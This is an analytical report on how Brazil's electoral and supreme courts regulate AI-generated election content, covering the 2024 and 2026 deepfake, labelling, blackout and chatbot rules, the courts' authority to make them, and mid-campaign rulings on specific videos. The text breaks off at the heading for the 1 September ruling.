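# Courts as fast regulators of AI-generated content: Brazil's electoral and supreme courts, and the costs to the rule of law

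## Why courts came to regulate AI-generated content in Brazil

Brazil regulates AI-generated content in elections mainly through its courts. The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) runs national elections, writes the detailed rules for them and judges the disputes. The Supreme Federal Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, STF) decides constitutional questions and some criminal cases. Since 2024 the electoral court has restricted deepfakes (synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice), and in 2026 it told AI providers not to recommend candidates. The Supreme Court has changed when platforms are liable for what their users post. Congress has had a bill on platforms before it since 2020 and one on AI since 2023, but had enacted neither by early December 2026.

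### A fake in the last days of a campaign

Ordinary civil suits in Brazil are too slow to resolve a dispute over a video released days before an election. If a video of a candidate admitting to a bribe appears on the Thursday before a Sunday vote, and the candidate sues, claiming it was made with AI, the defendant has fifteen working days to answer. The answer alone could arrive more than two weeks after the vote, with evidence, judgment and appeals still to come. A court can eventually award damages, and an electoral court can even remove a winner who cheated, but neither remedy can undo the video's effect on voters on election day.

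False leaflets and doctored photographs posed the same problem long before generative AI, which mostly makes convincing fakes cheaper to produce. Coutinho (2026), in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*, reported the views that Floriano de Azevedo Marques, one of the electoral court's seven judges, held in June 2026. Azevedo Marques was mainly concerned about systems that can simulate real people, and less worried about the AI inside search engines and advertising tools, since campaigns had lived with it for years. The judge compared the court's preparations to those of a country exposed to tsunamis, and was certain that some new application would challenge electoral law and that the court would have to learn to deal with it.

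The election deadline also makes a wrongful removal hard to undo. Suppose a candidate claims that a genuine video is fake. An order that takes it down on the Friday before the vote keeps a true fact from voters when they could use it, and a reversal in November comes too late to help them. The deadline is therefore a strong reason to decide quickly but not a reason to order removal, although it is easy to mistake one for the other.

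### One institution, three jobs

Brazil set up a separate system of electoral justice with its Electoral Code of 1932. Politicians had controlled elections until then, and reformers handed the work to judges to stop fraud. The electoral court sits at the top. Each of the 26 states and the Federal District has a regional electoral court, and local electoral judges work below those. In many other democracies, a commission or a ministry runs the vote, the legislature writes the campaign rules, and the ordinary courts hear complaints. Brazil's electoral judges run the vote, hear complaints, and write many of the campaign rules, filling in the details under the statutes that Congress passes.

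Brazil's top electoral court both writes the rules on AI in elections and judges cases under them. In February 2024, the full court approved a resolution restricting AI in that year's municipal elections. The next day its president, Alexandre de Moraes, warned that candidates who used AI to harm opponents would lose their registration or, if already elected, their mandate (Grattan, *Brazil Justice Moraes warns political candidates not to use AI against opponents*, Reuters). The electoral courts would hear any case against such a candidate, with Moraes's own court at the top. On 2 March 2026, the court unanimously approved restrictions for that year's elections, seven months before the first round on 4 October (Richter 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*).

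This design is sensible in that the people who run the vote know its calendar and can act without waiting for another agency. But someone who thinks a rule exceeds the court's powers may have to challenge it before the judges who voted for it. Presidential races, the most important contests, also have the fewest layers of review. A complaint about a mayoral race starts with a local judge and can be appealed to higher courts, whereas a complaint about a presidential campaign starts at the electoral court itself and can be appealed only to the Supreme Court, on constitutional questions.

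### Seven seats and a rotating presidency

Three of the electoral court's members come from the Supreme Court and two from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional federal law. The president of the republic appoints the other two, who are lawyers, as Brasil de Fato explained when Cármen Lúcia became the court's president in June 2024. Members serve two years and can serve a second consecutive term. The court's presidency rotates and, as Rede Onda Digital noted, always goes to a Supreme Court justice.

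Moraes presided over the general election of 2022, Cármen Lúcia over the municipal elections of 2024, and Kassio Nunes Marques, who took office on 12 May 2026, over the general election of that year. For both the 2024 and 2026 elections, the court approved its AI rules under one president and applied them in the campaign under the next. There was some continuity, because each successor had been vice-president when the court voted on the rules.

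The rest of the bench turns over almost as fast. Of the seven judges in place when Cármen Lúcia became president, three (Nunes Marques, André Mendonça and Azevedo Marques) were still members in mid-June 2026. One member's first term was due to end on 19 September 2026, fifteen days before the first round, according to the TSE's list, *Justices*. There was more continuity over a shorter period. Of the seven judges named in the TSE's management report on Cármen Lúcia's presidency, only she had left by June, when Dias Toffoli took the vacant seat (IstoÉ, *Dias Toffoli assume TSE e promete soberania do voto eleitoral*, 2026).

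Brazilian commentators expected the electoral court's policy to change with its president. Correio Braziliense's *Menos protagonismo do TSE* (2026) reported in January an expectation that the court would keep a lower profile under Nunes Marques and Mendonça, both of whom former president Jair Bolsonaro had named to the Supreme Court. Edson Fachin and Moraes, who had led the institutional response to attacks on the voting machines and the result in 2022, would meanwhile hold the presidency and vice-presidency of the Supreme Court. Whether or not the forecast came true, informed observers expected the same court to behave differently because another justice would chair it, which suggests that a campaign could not learn all it needed to know from the text of the rules.

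The Supreme Court has eleven seats. The president nominates its justices, the Senate confirms them, and they may serve until the age of 75. Three of them always sit on the electoral court as well. With a full bench, six votes make a majority, so these three can supply half the votes needed to uphold an electoral court decision. Under Súmula 72, a long-standing summary of the Supreme Court's case law, they may take part even if they voted on the same case in the electoral court.

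A dispute over the governorship of Rio de Janeiro exposed the overlap in membership between the two courts in April 2026. The Supreme Court had to settle how the state would choose someone to finish the current term. According to Correio Braziliense's *Caso do RJ expõe racha no STF* (2026), the justices who also sat on the electoral court, then Cármen Lúcia, Nunes Marques and Mendonça, disliked the prospect of their colleagues revising that court's decision. They joined Luiz Fux in favour of an indirect election by secret ballot, while Cristiano Zanin wanted a direct one. Flávio Dino then halted the judgment at four votes to one, with three of the four cast by sitting members of the electoral court. These votes do not show that the three were defending their own institution, since a judge will probably hold the same legal view on both courts. But because the courts share members, an appeal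 from one to the other brings in fewer new judges than the formal court structure suggests.

### Resolutions, injunctions and rulings

A resolution is a regulation that the full electoral court votes on before the campaign. It names no defendant and binds every candidate, party and platform within its scope. The court's other decisions on AI content mostly arise from complaints about particular posts.

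In such a dispute, a judge can issue an injunction, an urgent and provisional order, before hearing the whole case. The judge considers only whether the complaint looks well founded and whether waiting would cause harm. A platform may therefore have to remove a video before any court has made a final ruling that it is fake.

A single-judge decision is one made by a single member of the court, whatever the stage of the case. That member can grant an injunction alone and, in some cases, close the case alone. During a campaign, injunctions usually come from a single judge, because one judge can act in an afternoon and seven cannot easily meet that fast. In a full-court ruling, the members vote and can confirm or reverse a colleague's decision.

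In practice, the timing of the full court's review matters, and it can be quick. On 30 September 2026, four days before the first round, the electoral court's members were voting on the removal of false posts about Our Lady of Aparecida, Brazil's patron saint (Diario de Pernambuco, *Quem são os ministros do TSE que votam derrubada de posts falsos*, 2026). When the vote comes after election day, however, one judge's provisional order has already decided whether the content stayed online during the campaign. Single justices can also hold back a full-court ruling, as Dino did in the Rio case, or direct an investigation for years, as Moraes has done in the Supreme Court's inquiries into online attacks on institutions.

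The Supreme Court can also issue a thesis, a short statement of law adopted with a ruling to guide later cases. It used one in 2025 to change platform liability. A thesis comes from a lawsuit between named parties, but for a platform's lawyers it works much like a regulation.

### What Congress had and had not passed

Congress has passed laws on campaign advertising and online platforms, but none of them was a response to AI fakes of candidates. The Elections Law of 1997 covers campaign advertising, and the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014 covers platforms. In 2025, within weeks of a public outcry, Congress also passed a law protecting children online, so it can act quickly on platforms when it wants to.

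The first serious attempt at a broader law was the platform bill, PL 2630/2020, on freedom, responsibility and transparency on the internet. Most Brazilians know it as the "fake news bill". The Senate passed it in 2020, and Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato do Presidente* (2021) set up a working group on it in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, but it never became law. Leitão's opinion column *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026) argues that a campaign in the name of free expression stopped the bill in 2023. Jornal de Brasília's *Big techs usam PL das Fake News como fantasma contra regulação* (2026) reported in July that technology companies were invoking the bill to keep deputies from voting on a separate competition bill.

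The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, got further. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed nearly 200 amendments. As Brasil de Fato (2024) described it, the bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people and their rights, and sets different obligations for each level. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). In July 2026 Congress postponed the vote until after the elections, so companies had to adapt to the electoral court's demands without a general AI law, as reported in Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). By October, 37 other proposals had been attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), and in late November Leitão still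 described it as stalled. Even if the Chamber had passed it, a general law on risky AI systems would have left much of the regulation of campaign videos to other institutions.

After the election the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, tried a narrower route. On 28 October he announced a working group to write rules for digital platforms into the Electoral Code. He said the aim was to set known criteria, not to censor anyone (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta quer votar sistema distrital misto e regras para redes sociais*). *André Figueiredo e Afonso Motta integram grupo de trabalho* (Isaque, 2026) reported on 17 November that the group was to have 19 deputies from 19 parties and fifteen days to produce a proposal. Hugo Motta had promised a vote by mid-November. On 2 December *Projeto para estabelecer regras para redes sociais nas eleições trava na Câmara* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported that the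 group had never met and that the bill would probably wait until 2027. Under Article 16 of the Constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of its taking effect, so the rules would have to be in force by about the start of October 2027 to govern the municipal elections of 2028.

How one judges the courts depends a good deal on how one reads this record. On one reading, Congress has failed to act and the courts are acting in its place. Leitão's column fits this reading, since it describes a bloc of deputies who postpone bills at the request of technology companies. On the other reading, Congress considered these proposals and chose not to adopt them, a decision that belongs to elected politicians. Nikolas Ferreira, a deputy whom Leitão counts in that bloc, opposes the competition bill because he sees it as state interference that would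 open the way to censorship. The stalled bills fit both readings, and they explain why the courts had room to act without establishing that the courts had the authority to do so.

### Seven requirements

Judging how the courts regulate AI-generated content requires a standard that does not depend on whether one likes the result. This report uses seven requirements of the rule of law, most of which have a basis in Brazil's Constitution of 1988.

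The judge's power should come from the Constitution or a statute, not merely from the lack of a statute. The rule should be clear and public early enough for campaigns, voters and platforms to follow it. Anyone who loses a post or an account should have the right to be heard, which means learning of the case and having a chance to answer. The order should give reasons specific enough for an outsider to see what was unlawful about the post. Someone other than the first judge should be able to review the order on appeal, in time for the review to matter. The judge should be impartial, with no personal stake in the dispute. Courts should treat similar cases alike, whichever candidate benefits.

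Speed strains some of these seven requirements more than others. Hearings, reasons and appeals take time, and many legal systems let a judge act first and hear the other side afterwards when delay would do real damage. An urgent order can fairly be judged by how soon the hearing follows and how much the order restricts in the meantime. Congress and the courts can settle who may do what years before a campaign opens, so an approaching election does not excuse a gap in statutory authority. Most of what is needed to secure an impartial judge can also be done in advance, through rules on who hears which case and who must step aside. Equal treatment is the hardest of the seven to check, because a single order almost never reveals whether a judge would have done the same for the other side. Checking it requires comparing many orders, including refusals.

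## The electoral court's AI rules and its power to write them

Brazil's electoral court (TSE) put its AI rules for elections inside Resolution 23.610 of 2019 rather than in a separate code. That resolution governs "electoral propaganda", the Brazilian term for campaign advertising of every kind, including a candidate's own posts. The court added the first AI rules in February 2024 through *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) and extended them in March 2026 through *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Numbers such as 9-B and 9-C mark articles that the court added later.

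### Labels and deepfakes

Under Article 9-B of the TSE's 2024 text, a campaign that uses AI to create, replace, merge or alter images or sounds must tell the audience so, explicitly and prominently, and name the technology. An audio message must open with the notice. A still image needs a watermark and a mention in its audio description, a video must meet the requirements for both audio and still images, and a leaflet needs a notice on every page. The court exempted ordinary production work, such as retouching to improve picture quality, logos, and montages that put a candidate beside an ally as if they had posed together. A campaign may also use a labelled chatbot or avatar to talk to voters, but the chatbot may not pose as the candidate or any other real person.

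Article 9-C bans campaigns from using fabricated or manipulated content to spread notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts that could harm the balance of the contest or the integrity of the process. It also bans them from using deepfakes to help or harm a candidacy. The article defines a deepfake as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. The deepfake ban applies even if the person agreed, and its wording does not require that the content be false or that anyone be deceived. Read literally, it would prohibit a candidate from using a clone of her own voice to read out her manifesto.

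It was still unclear whether the definition of a deepfake should be read literally when the court revised the rules in 2026. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, describe a second interpretation, under which a deepfake must be hyper-realistic and look authentic. In March the court left the definition unchanged, and it set out a test only in September, in mid-campaign.

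The doubt matters because the two articles overlap. An avatar video of a candidate can look like labelled synthetic content, which Article 9-B allows, or like a deepfake, which Article 9-C forbids. The electoral lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the old distinction no longer holds, because generative AI can now produce what used to be typical of deepfakes without any base video. This lack of clarity is serious because the classification determines whether a campaign needs only a watermark or its candidate can lose office.

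### The last 72 hours

In 2026 the court added a blackout period. From 72 hours before the election until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is correctly labelled. Nunes Marques, the rapporteur who drafted the text and presented it to the other judges, explained in his vote, published with the TSE's resolution, that the aim was to exclude "unwanted surprises" at the most critical moment.

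Boselli and colleagues presume that the court wrote the new paragraph with an incident in Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, an AI-generated video falsely showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and urging people to vote for her rival Manuel Adorni. But Article 9-C already banned such videos at any time, so Boselli and colleagues suspect that the new paragraph may be redundant.

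The blackout goes further than Article 9-C's deepfake ban, which covers only audio and video, because it also applies to still images. If the ban covers only deepfakes that look authentic, the blackout also adds labelled cartoons and obvious avatars. It is easier to apply as well, since a judge on the Friday before a vote has to decide only whether a clip is new, synthetic and shows a candidate or public figure, not whether it deceives anyone. But it also bans some honest, labelled speech in the days when voters are most attentive. A candidate who wants to answer a late attack has to do so without AI imagery of the people involved.

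### Duties of platforms and AI companies

Article 9-D places a duty of care on platforms that carry political content. Under the TSE's 2024 text, they must adopt and publish measures against claims that are notoriously untrue or seriously out of context and could affect the integrity of the election. These measures include complaint channels, improvements to recommendation systems and an impact assessment in each election year. A platform that detects such content, or receives a user report about it, must act at once to stop its promotion, monetisation and circulation, without waiting for a court order. The electoral courts can also order a platform to promote a correction free of charge, with the same reach as the falsehood it was paid to promote.

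Article 9-E also makes platforms share civil and administrative liability for certain content if they do not remove it immediately during the election period. The 2024 list had five categories: anti-democratic acts, false claims about the electoral process, threats against electoral officials and judicial buildings, hate speech, and unlabelled AI content. In 2026 the TSE widened the AI category to any synthetic content that breaks its rules, and added political violence against women. It also required platforms to remove "substantially equivalent" posts without a new order once they know that an electoral court has ordered a post down.

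These articles give a platform more reason to delete posts than to keep them, because it is liable for unlawful posts it leaves up and usually loses little by deleting lawful ones. The court partly addressed this in Article 28, which requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and to offer an appeal. Boselli and colleagues welcome this as the first due-process duty of its kind in the electoral rules, but note that it covers only certain categories of paid, promoted content. A user can also ask a judge to restore a post, but must then show that it was lawful.

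The most novel paragraph, Article 28, § 1-C, applies to AI companies. Even when a user asks, their systems may not rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, give opinions on them, or favour or disfavour them "directly or indirectly". They also may not produce nude or sexual images of candidates, or campaign material that amounts to political violence against women. Boselli and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34, used chatbots as a source of information. They worry that chatbots give wrong answers in private, where no journalist or rival campaign can spot the error. But the rule covers much more than wrong answers. If a voter asks which candidates want to lower the fuel tax, a chatbot has to list them in some order, which could count as ranking them.

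Companies could find it hard to comply. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio, said in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that they might have to make structural changes, because they could not easily build a separate version of a model for the election period. The electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser added that the court had had cooperation agreements with social media companies since 2018 but had no similar agreement with OpenAI and would probably not have one in time for October. To check compliance, the electoral prosecution service (Ministério Público Eleitoral) arranged with Archegas's institute to monitor what the main AI systems said about the campaigns for president, governor and senator and to produce monthly reports.

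Article 125-B, also new in 2026, requires platforms to write a compliance plan with measurable indicators for each of their main duties. Boselli and colleagues found two gaps: the article does not clearly require companies to publish their plans, and, in their reading, it exempts companies that sell no political promotion. The full court left the plans' terms, deadlines and guidelines to its president, who sets them by ordinance, so much of the duty's content depends on one judge.

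### Loss of registration or mandate

Candidates face the heaviest penalty. Under Article 9-C, § 2, a breach of either of the article's bans constitutes abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and the candidate loses their registration or, after the election, their office.

This penalty comes from Complementary Law 64 of 1990, which lets electoral judges remove candidates for abuse of power or misuse of the media. The court had applied the law to online conduct before any AI rule existed, when it removed a state deputy from Paraná who had spread false claims about the voting machines on election day. A panel of the Supreme Court restored that decision in June 2022. The Ministério Público Eleitoral quotes the thesis from the case, under which a politician who makes unfounded attacks on the voting system can lose office and be barred from running for eight years.

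The court's own addition is the automatic link between deepfakes and abuse. The Paraná thesis holds that such attacks can amount to abuse, and under the 1990 law judges weigh how grave the circumstances were. Read literally, Article 9-C skips that weighing and makes every deepfake an abuse, regardless of how many people saw it. A companion regulation, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026), is slightly less rigid. It classes any unlawful use of synthetic content as misuse of the media, but as abuse of political and economic power only where the circumstances of the case support it.

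### From draft to vote

The 2026 rules took eleven weeks to make. On 15 December 2025 Cármen Lúcia, then the court's president, put Nunes Marques in charge of the revision, with a working group drawn mostly from the court's own staff. The court opened the drafts to public comment from 19 to 30 January, as recorded by Data Privacy Brasil (2026), which submitted a response. The court held hearings from 3 to 5 February, with the session on propaganda on the 4th. It also held its first hearing for Indigenous peoples, in Belém.

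The public and the regional courts sent in 1,618 suggestions across all the resolutions, including 326 on propaganda. The TSE says the total was 60% higher than in the previous cycle. The court documented its treatment of public comments better than most legislatures do. It published a 232-page table, *Contribuições SRE*, with columns for the draft text, the suggestions and the rapporteur's decision on them.

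Some comments changed the final rules. The draft would have allowed private individuals to pay to promote criticism of the government before the official campaign. Speakers at the hearings attacked this as a loophole for negative advertising, and the court dropped it. Several civil-society groups, including ARTIGO 19, Aláfia Lab and IRIS, where Boselli and colleagues work, asked for duties on AI providers, and the court adopted them. Boselli and colleagues are therefore praising their own proposal when they praise the chatbot rules, which makes their criticisms of the other articles more telling.

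On 2 March, three days before the legal deadline, Nunes Marques presented the text. According to the TSE's short record of the vote, Cármen Lúcia noted that the judges already knew the proposal in detail and asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody did. Such participation makes a rule better informed and easier to accept, but it cannot give the court a power that Congress withheld.

### What the statutes allow

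Congress gave the electoral court its power to write resolutions. The current *Código Eleitoral*, which dates from 1965, directs the court to issue instructions for its "faithful execution", and Article 23 lets the court issue those it considers convenient. The preambles of the 2024 and 2026 resolutions also cite two articles of the Elections Law, Law 9.504 of 1997. Article 57-J requires the court to regulate the law's internet campaigning provisions in line with the technology available at each election. Article 105 limits the court's power to issue instructions. As Nunes Marques restated those limits in the vote on the TSE's companion resolution, the court must issue its instructions by 5 March of the election year, must hold a public hearing first, and may neither restrict rights nor create sanctions that the statute does not contain.

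The essay *Poder regulamentar do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* sets out Brazil's strict doctrine on ordinary government regulations, under which they cannot create obligations, prohibitions or punishments, because Article 5 of the Constitution says only a law can oblige anyone to do anything. It treats the electoral court's power to regulate as a peculiarity of Brazilian electoral justice. Lawyers disagree about how far that power differs from the ordinary kind. In Courthouse News, Neisser took a generous view of the court's authority over digital technology, which he said Congress had widened because technology outpaces legislation. He still held that the court could not use a resolution to invent penalties or crimes, or to make lawful conduct unlawful. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, thought it quite reasonable for the court to fill in existing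 rules but called AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory".

Nunes Marques's votes assert that the new text complies with Article 105, without testing each prohibition against it. Doing so gives uneven results.

The labelling rule fits fairly easily within the court's rule-making power, because it regulates how campaigns present their advertising without prohibiting any message. The ban on deceptive fakes also has a basis in statute. Article 323 of the Electoral Code, as Congress amended it in 2021, makes it a crime to spread facts about candidates that one knows to be untrue, or to produce a video with untrue content about them. But the deepfake ban also covers content that deceives nobody, and there it lacks that basis. No statute forbids a candidate to use a labelled clone of her own voice to say something true. Under Neisser's test, this part of the ban appears to create a new unlawful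 act, and the blackout period has the same weakness.

The fine for deepfakes also comes from an odd source, Article 57-D of the Elections Law, a provision on free expression that bans anonymity in online campaigning. Article 9-H of the court's rules applies that existing fine to conduct that Congress did not mention in Article 57-D.

A defender of the chatbot rule could start from Article 57-C of the Elections Law, which forbids companies to carry electoral propaganda on their websites, even free of charge. A chatbot that tells a million users to vote for one candidate resembles a company campaigning. The analogy is decent for an outright endorsement but much weaker for a comparison that a voter asked for, since the voter is looking for information and the company is not trying to win anyone over.

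### The 2022 resolution and ADI 7261

The Supreme Court has considered the limits of this power in a case about an earlier, harsher regulation, Resolution 23.714. The electoral court adopted it on 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off. At that session, Moraes, then the court's president, cited a 436% rise in political violence on social media since the 2018 campaign (Peduzzi, 2022).

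Fachin (2022), a vote by the Supreme Court justice who handled the challenge, reproduces the whole text, which banned sharing facts "known to be untrue or gravely decontextualised" that affect the integrity of the electoral process. Platforms had two hours to obey a takedown order, or one hour from two days before the election until three days after it. They could be fined between R$100,000 and R$150,000 for each further hour. The court's president could extend a full-court decision to identical posts elsewhere without a new vote, and the court could temporarily suspend accounts that persistently published disinformation about the election. If a platform repeatedly disobeyed, the president could block access to it for up to 24 hours, and the period doubled with each new breach.

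The Prosecutor-General, Augusto Aras, challenged the resolution the next day through a direct action of unconstitutionality (ADI), a suit that asks the Supreme Court to strike down a rule without waiting for someone to be punished under it. Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025) summarises the case, ADI 7261. Aras argued that only Congress could create such prohibitions and fines, that the ban could silence legitimate criticism, that suspending an account restrains speech not yet made, and that the power to extend decisions gave one judge authority that belonged to all seven judges of the electoral court.

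Fachin refused an injunction almost immediately. The Procuradoria-Geral da República (2022) had appealed by the evening of 23 October, and Fachin's vote went to the full court's online session on the 25th. The run-off was days away, and he wanted the Supreme Court to defer to the electoral court and allow it "an arc of regulatory experimentation". He argued that the Elections Law dated from 1997, when fake news was unknown, so a regulation that only repeated it would be useless. He saw no censorship, because judges would act after publication and only during the election. He wrote that democracies must protect the normality of elections "even with bitter and borderline remedies".

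Some of this reasoning is weak. Article 105 sets a deadline of 5 March, but the court issued this resolution in late October, after the first round. Fachin did not mention Article 105 in his vote. He also wrote that the resolution did not contemplate suspending internet providers or messaging services, only controlling profiles, channels and accounts, although the text he had just quoted allowed a day-long block of an entire platform. He may have meant that the company itself could go on operating, but the effect on users would have been almost the same.

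On the fines, he answered that judges could weigh proportionality case by case. A better answer would have been that an hourly fine pushes a company to obey an order rather than punishing it for a past act. The Code of Civil Procedure allows such fines, and the electoral court relied on the Code for another provision of the 2026 rules.

In the final ruling on 19 December 2023, more than a year after the election, the majority upheld the resolution in full. According to Global Freedom of Expression, Fachin answered the argument about Congress by saying that the pending bills were not yet law and that electoral authorities could not rely on future legislation to protect an election already under way. Moraes, who was president of the electoral court when it adopted the resolution, voted to uphold it and called it a tool of democratic self-defence.

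André Mendonça dissented in part. He would have struck down the suspension of accounts and the blocking of platforms, because both prevent unlawful speech by blocking everything a person might say later. He also warned that a power this wide would make the platform bill in Congress largely unnecessary, and that such broad rules were mainly for legislators to write. In March 2026 Mendonça was one of the seven judges who unanimously approved the new AI rules. He may have found them more acceptable in one respect, since their new Article 38-A lets judges order the removal only of fake, untraceable or automated profiles that repeatedly break the law, and only in a court case with a full defence. Platforms may still delete fake or automated profiles without a court order.

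ADI 7261 settles less about AI than its outcome suggests. The Supreme Court approved a regulation against falsehoods about the voting process, enforced by orders against particular posts. Fachin's point that the control came after publication does not apply to the 72-hour blackout, which bans even lawful, labelled content before anyone posts it. The case also did not involve duties on companies whose software answers questions. The ruling shows that the Supreme Court will read the electoral court's mandate broadly and will not assume that the statute forbids what it does not mention.

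### Writing rules and judging cases under them

Critics object that the electoral court both writes the rules and interprets them. Independent judges interpret a vague law passed by a legislature, but when the electoral court leaves "deepfake" or "indirectly" vague, it can decide later what the term means, when it knows which candidate is asking. For this reason, Global Freedom of Expression regards the 2023 ruling as a mixed outcome that strengthened the response to disinformation but put the electoral court at the centre of regulation and may blur the line between judging and legislating. In *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7261*, an article on the ruling, Zimpel and Marques (2025) ask whether the measures amount to prior restraint.

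One defence of the court's power to write the rules is that legislators would otherwise write them. The reformers of 1932 distrusted legislators because, as Neisser told Courthouse News, they had a direct interest in the results. That concern also applies to deepfakes, since deputies drafting a rule on attack videos would be regulating their own campaigns. The court's rules are also general. When it voted in March 2026, it could not know whose video would come before it in September. Article 105's deadline provides much of this protection against favouritism, because it makes the judges commit to the rules before the official campaign begins on 16 August.

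This argument works well for the 2024 and 2026 resolutions but poorly for the 2022 one, which the court wrote between the two rounds, when it knew who the two remaining candidates were. The argument also depends on the rules being precise enough to bind the judges who wrote them. The 2022 deadlines, which were set in hours, meet that condition better than the 2024 definition of a deepfake does.

Defenders also argue that Congress can override any resolution it dislikes by passing a law. That is true in the long run, and Congress's failure to do so after 2022 could be read as consent, but it is doubtful within a single election. The court may change its rules until seven months before an election, while under Article 16 of the Constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to elections held within a year. If an overriding law counted as such a change, Congress's deadline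 for undoing the March 2026 rules for that October's election would have passed before the court published a draft. In that case, after the court voted on 2 March, only the electoral court itself or the Supreme Court could have changed the rules in time.

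## Deciding what counts as a deepfake in mid-campaign

The electoral court narrowed its ban on deepfakes, Article 9-C, § 1, in the middle of the 2026 campaign without changing the text. In May, its judges interpreted the ban to cover any digital alteration of a person's image or voice made to help or harm a candidate. On 1 September, two weeks into the official campaign, they limited it to material that is realistic enough to pass for a real recording and is used as electoral propaganda.

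### The Fortaleza video

In 2024 Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in the north-eastern state of Ceará, posted a TikTok video of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo. AI had altered their speech so that they seemed to endorse him with a slogan meaning roughly "all in with Leitão". The first judge fined him R$15,000. The regional court cancelled the fine because it did not believe the video could help or harm a candidacy. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the rapporteur at the electoral court (TSE), restored it in a single-judge decision, which the full court unanimously upheld on 8 May 2026 (TSE, *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118*, 2026).

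Leitão's lawyers had argued that the video was plainly a joke, with editing too crude to fool anyone. They cited ADI 4.451, a Supreme Court ruling that protects satire and exaggeration about candidates. They also said that the regional courts had settled on requiring a deepfake to look plausible. At least one, the regional court of Maranhão, had done so when it treated a rudimentary satirical deepfake as protected speech. Finally, they argued that the deepfake ban in the first paragraph of Article 9-C applied only to content also covered by the article's opening clause, which bans fabricated content that spreads untrue facts in electoral propaganda.

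Cueva answered that the ban has an "objective nature". Falsifying content for electoral purposes breaks it, even without proof that the result could mislead voters. This reading fits the wording of the paragraph and spares judges from guessing what voters would believe. But Cueva's vote did not answer the argument about satire, even though that argument rested on a Supreme Court precedent. The other six judges simply joined the vote in a week-long online session. Judges in these sessions enter their votes without debating the case aloud, so the unanimity is fairly weak evidence of how firmly they held the objective reading.

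### An absent father at a party convention

The question arose again in a much more prominent case. On 25 July the Liberal Party (PL) nominated Flávio Bolsonaro for president at its convention. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was serving a criminal sentence, and the party showed an AI video of him instead. TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) quotes the simulated Bolsonaro as saying that he was "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asking supporters to welcome his son "with open arms". A federation of three left-wing parties, led by President Lula's Workers' Party (PT), asked the electoral court to take the video down, arguing that it was both a prohibited deepfake and unlawful early campaigning.

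Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that the March rules made no provision for AI videos at party conventions, and that by 30 July Moraes and Nunes Marques had taken opposite views of this video. Moraes was supervising Jair Bolsonaro's sentence at the Supreme Court, and Nunes Marques was now president of the electoral court.

The electoral court's members disagreed too. Fuzeira (2026) reported in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* that they had postponed a meeting on the subject planned for 13 August. One group wanted a broad ban that covered even small edits to image and sound, because they expected a narrower one to bring a flood of lawsuits. Others differed over the penalties, and some thought a fine was enough for conduct that can lead to a candidate losing office under the resolution. At that point, Fuzeira expected the court to reaffirm the ban.

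On 14 August the full TSE unanimously confirmed Mendonça's order to remove a video, though two judges explained the result differently (*Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000*, 2026). Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy allied with Lula, had posted the video on Instagram. It showed a football match in which Lula's team thrashed opponents who included Flávio Bolsonaro, and it had about 30,600 views and no visible AI label. Mendonça wrote that satire and sporting metaphors do not by themselves justify intervention, but that these images did not look merely caricatured, crude or obviously fictional, and that people scrolling through short clips might take them for real. The order was based on the missing label, and Farias was free to repost the video with one.

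Azevedo Marques agreed that the video should come down but thought it also broke the deepfake ban. He wrote that inventing speech for a person is a falsehood in itself, whoever benefits, because voters should decide based on real events. This is the best case for the objective reading. It gives a reason to ban even a flattering fake that deceives nobody, because the ban would protect the record of what public figures have said. The argument is much weaker for a cartoon, which adds nothing to that record.

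Eleven days later, Mendonça turned the distinction from the football case into a definition. In an order removing another video of Flávio Bolsonaro, he proposed that synthetic audio or video is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to be "objectively capable of producing a false perception of authenticity", according to Crítica's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026). Cueva also uses the word "objective", but to mean that a judge asks only whether someone altered the content for electoral purposes. Under Mendonça's definition, the judge must decide whether the content could fool a viewer, but needs no evidence that it fooled anyone.

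The judges had discussed deepfakes the week before at a closed-door meeting that Nunes Marques called, and made no official statement afterwards. Although courts routinely deliberate in private, the judges were working out a general definition for the whole campaign. The public had been able to comment on the resolution in January and February, but had no opportunity to comment on this definition.

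### The ruling of 1 September

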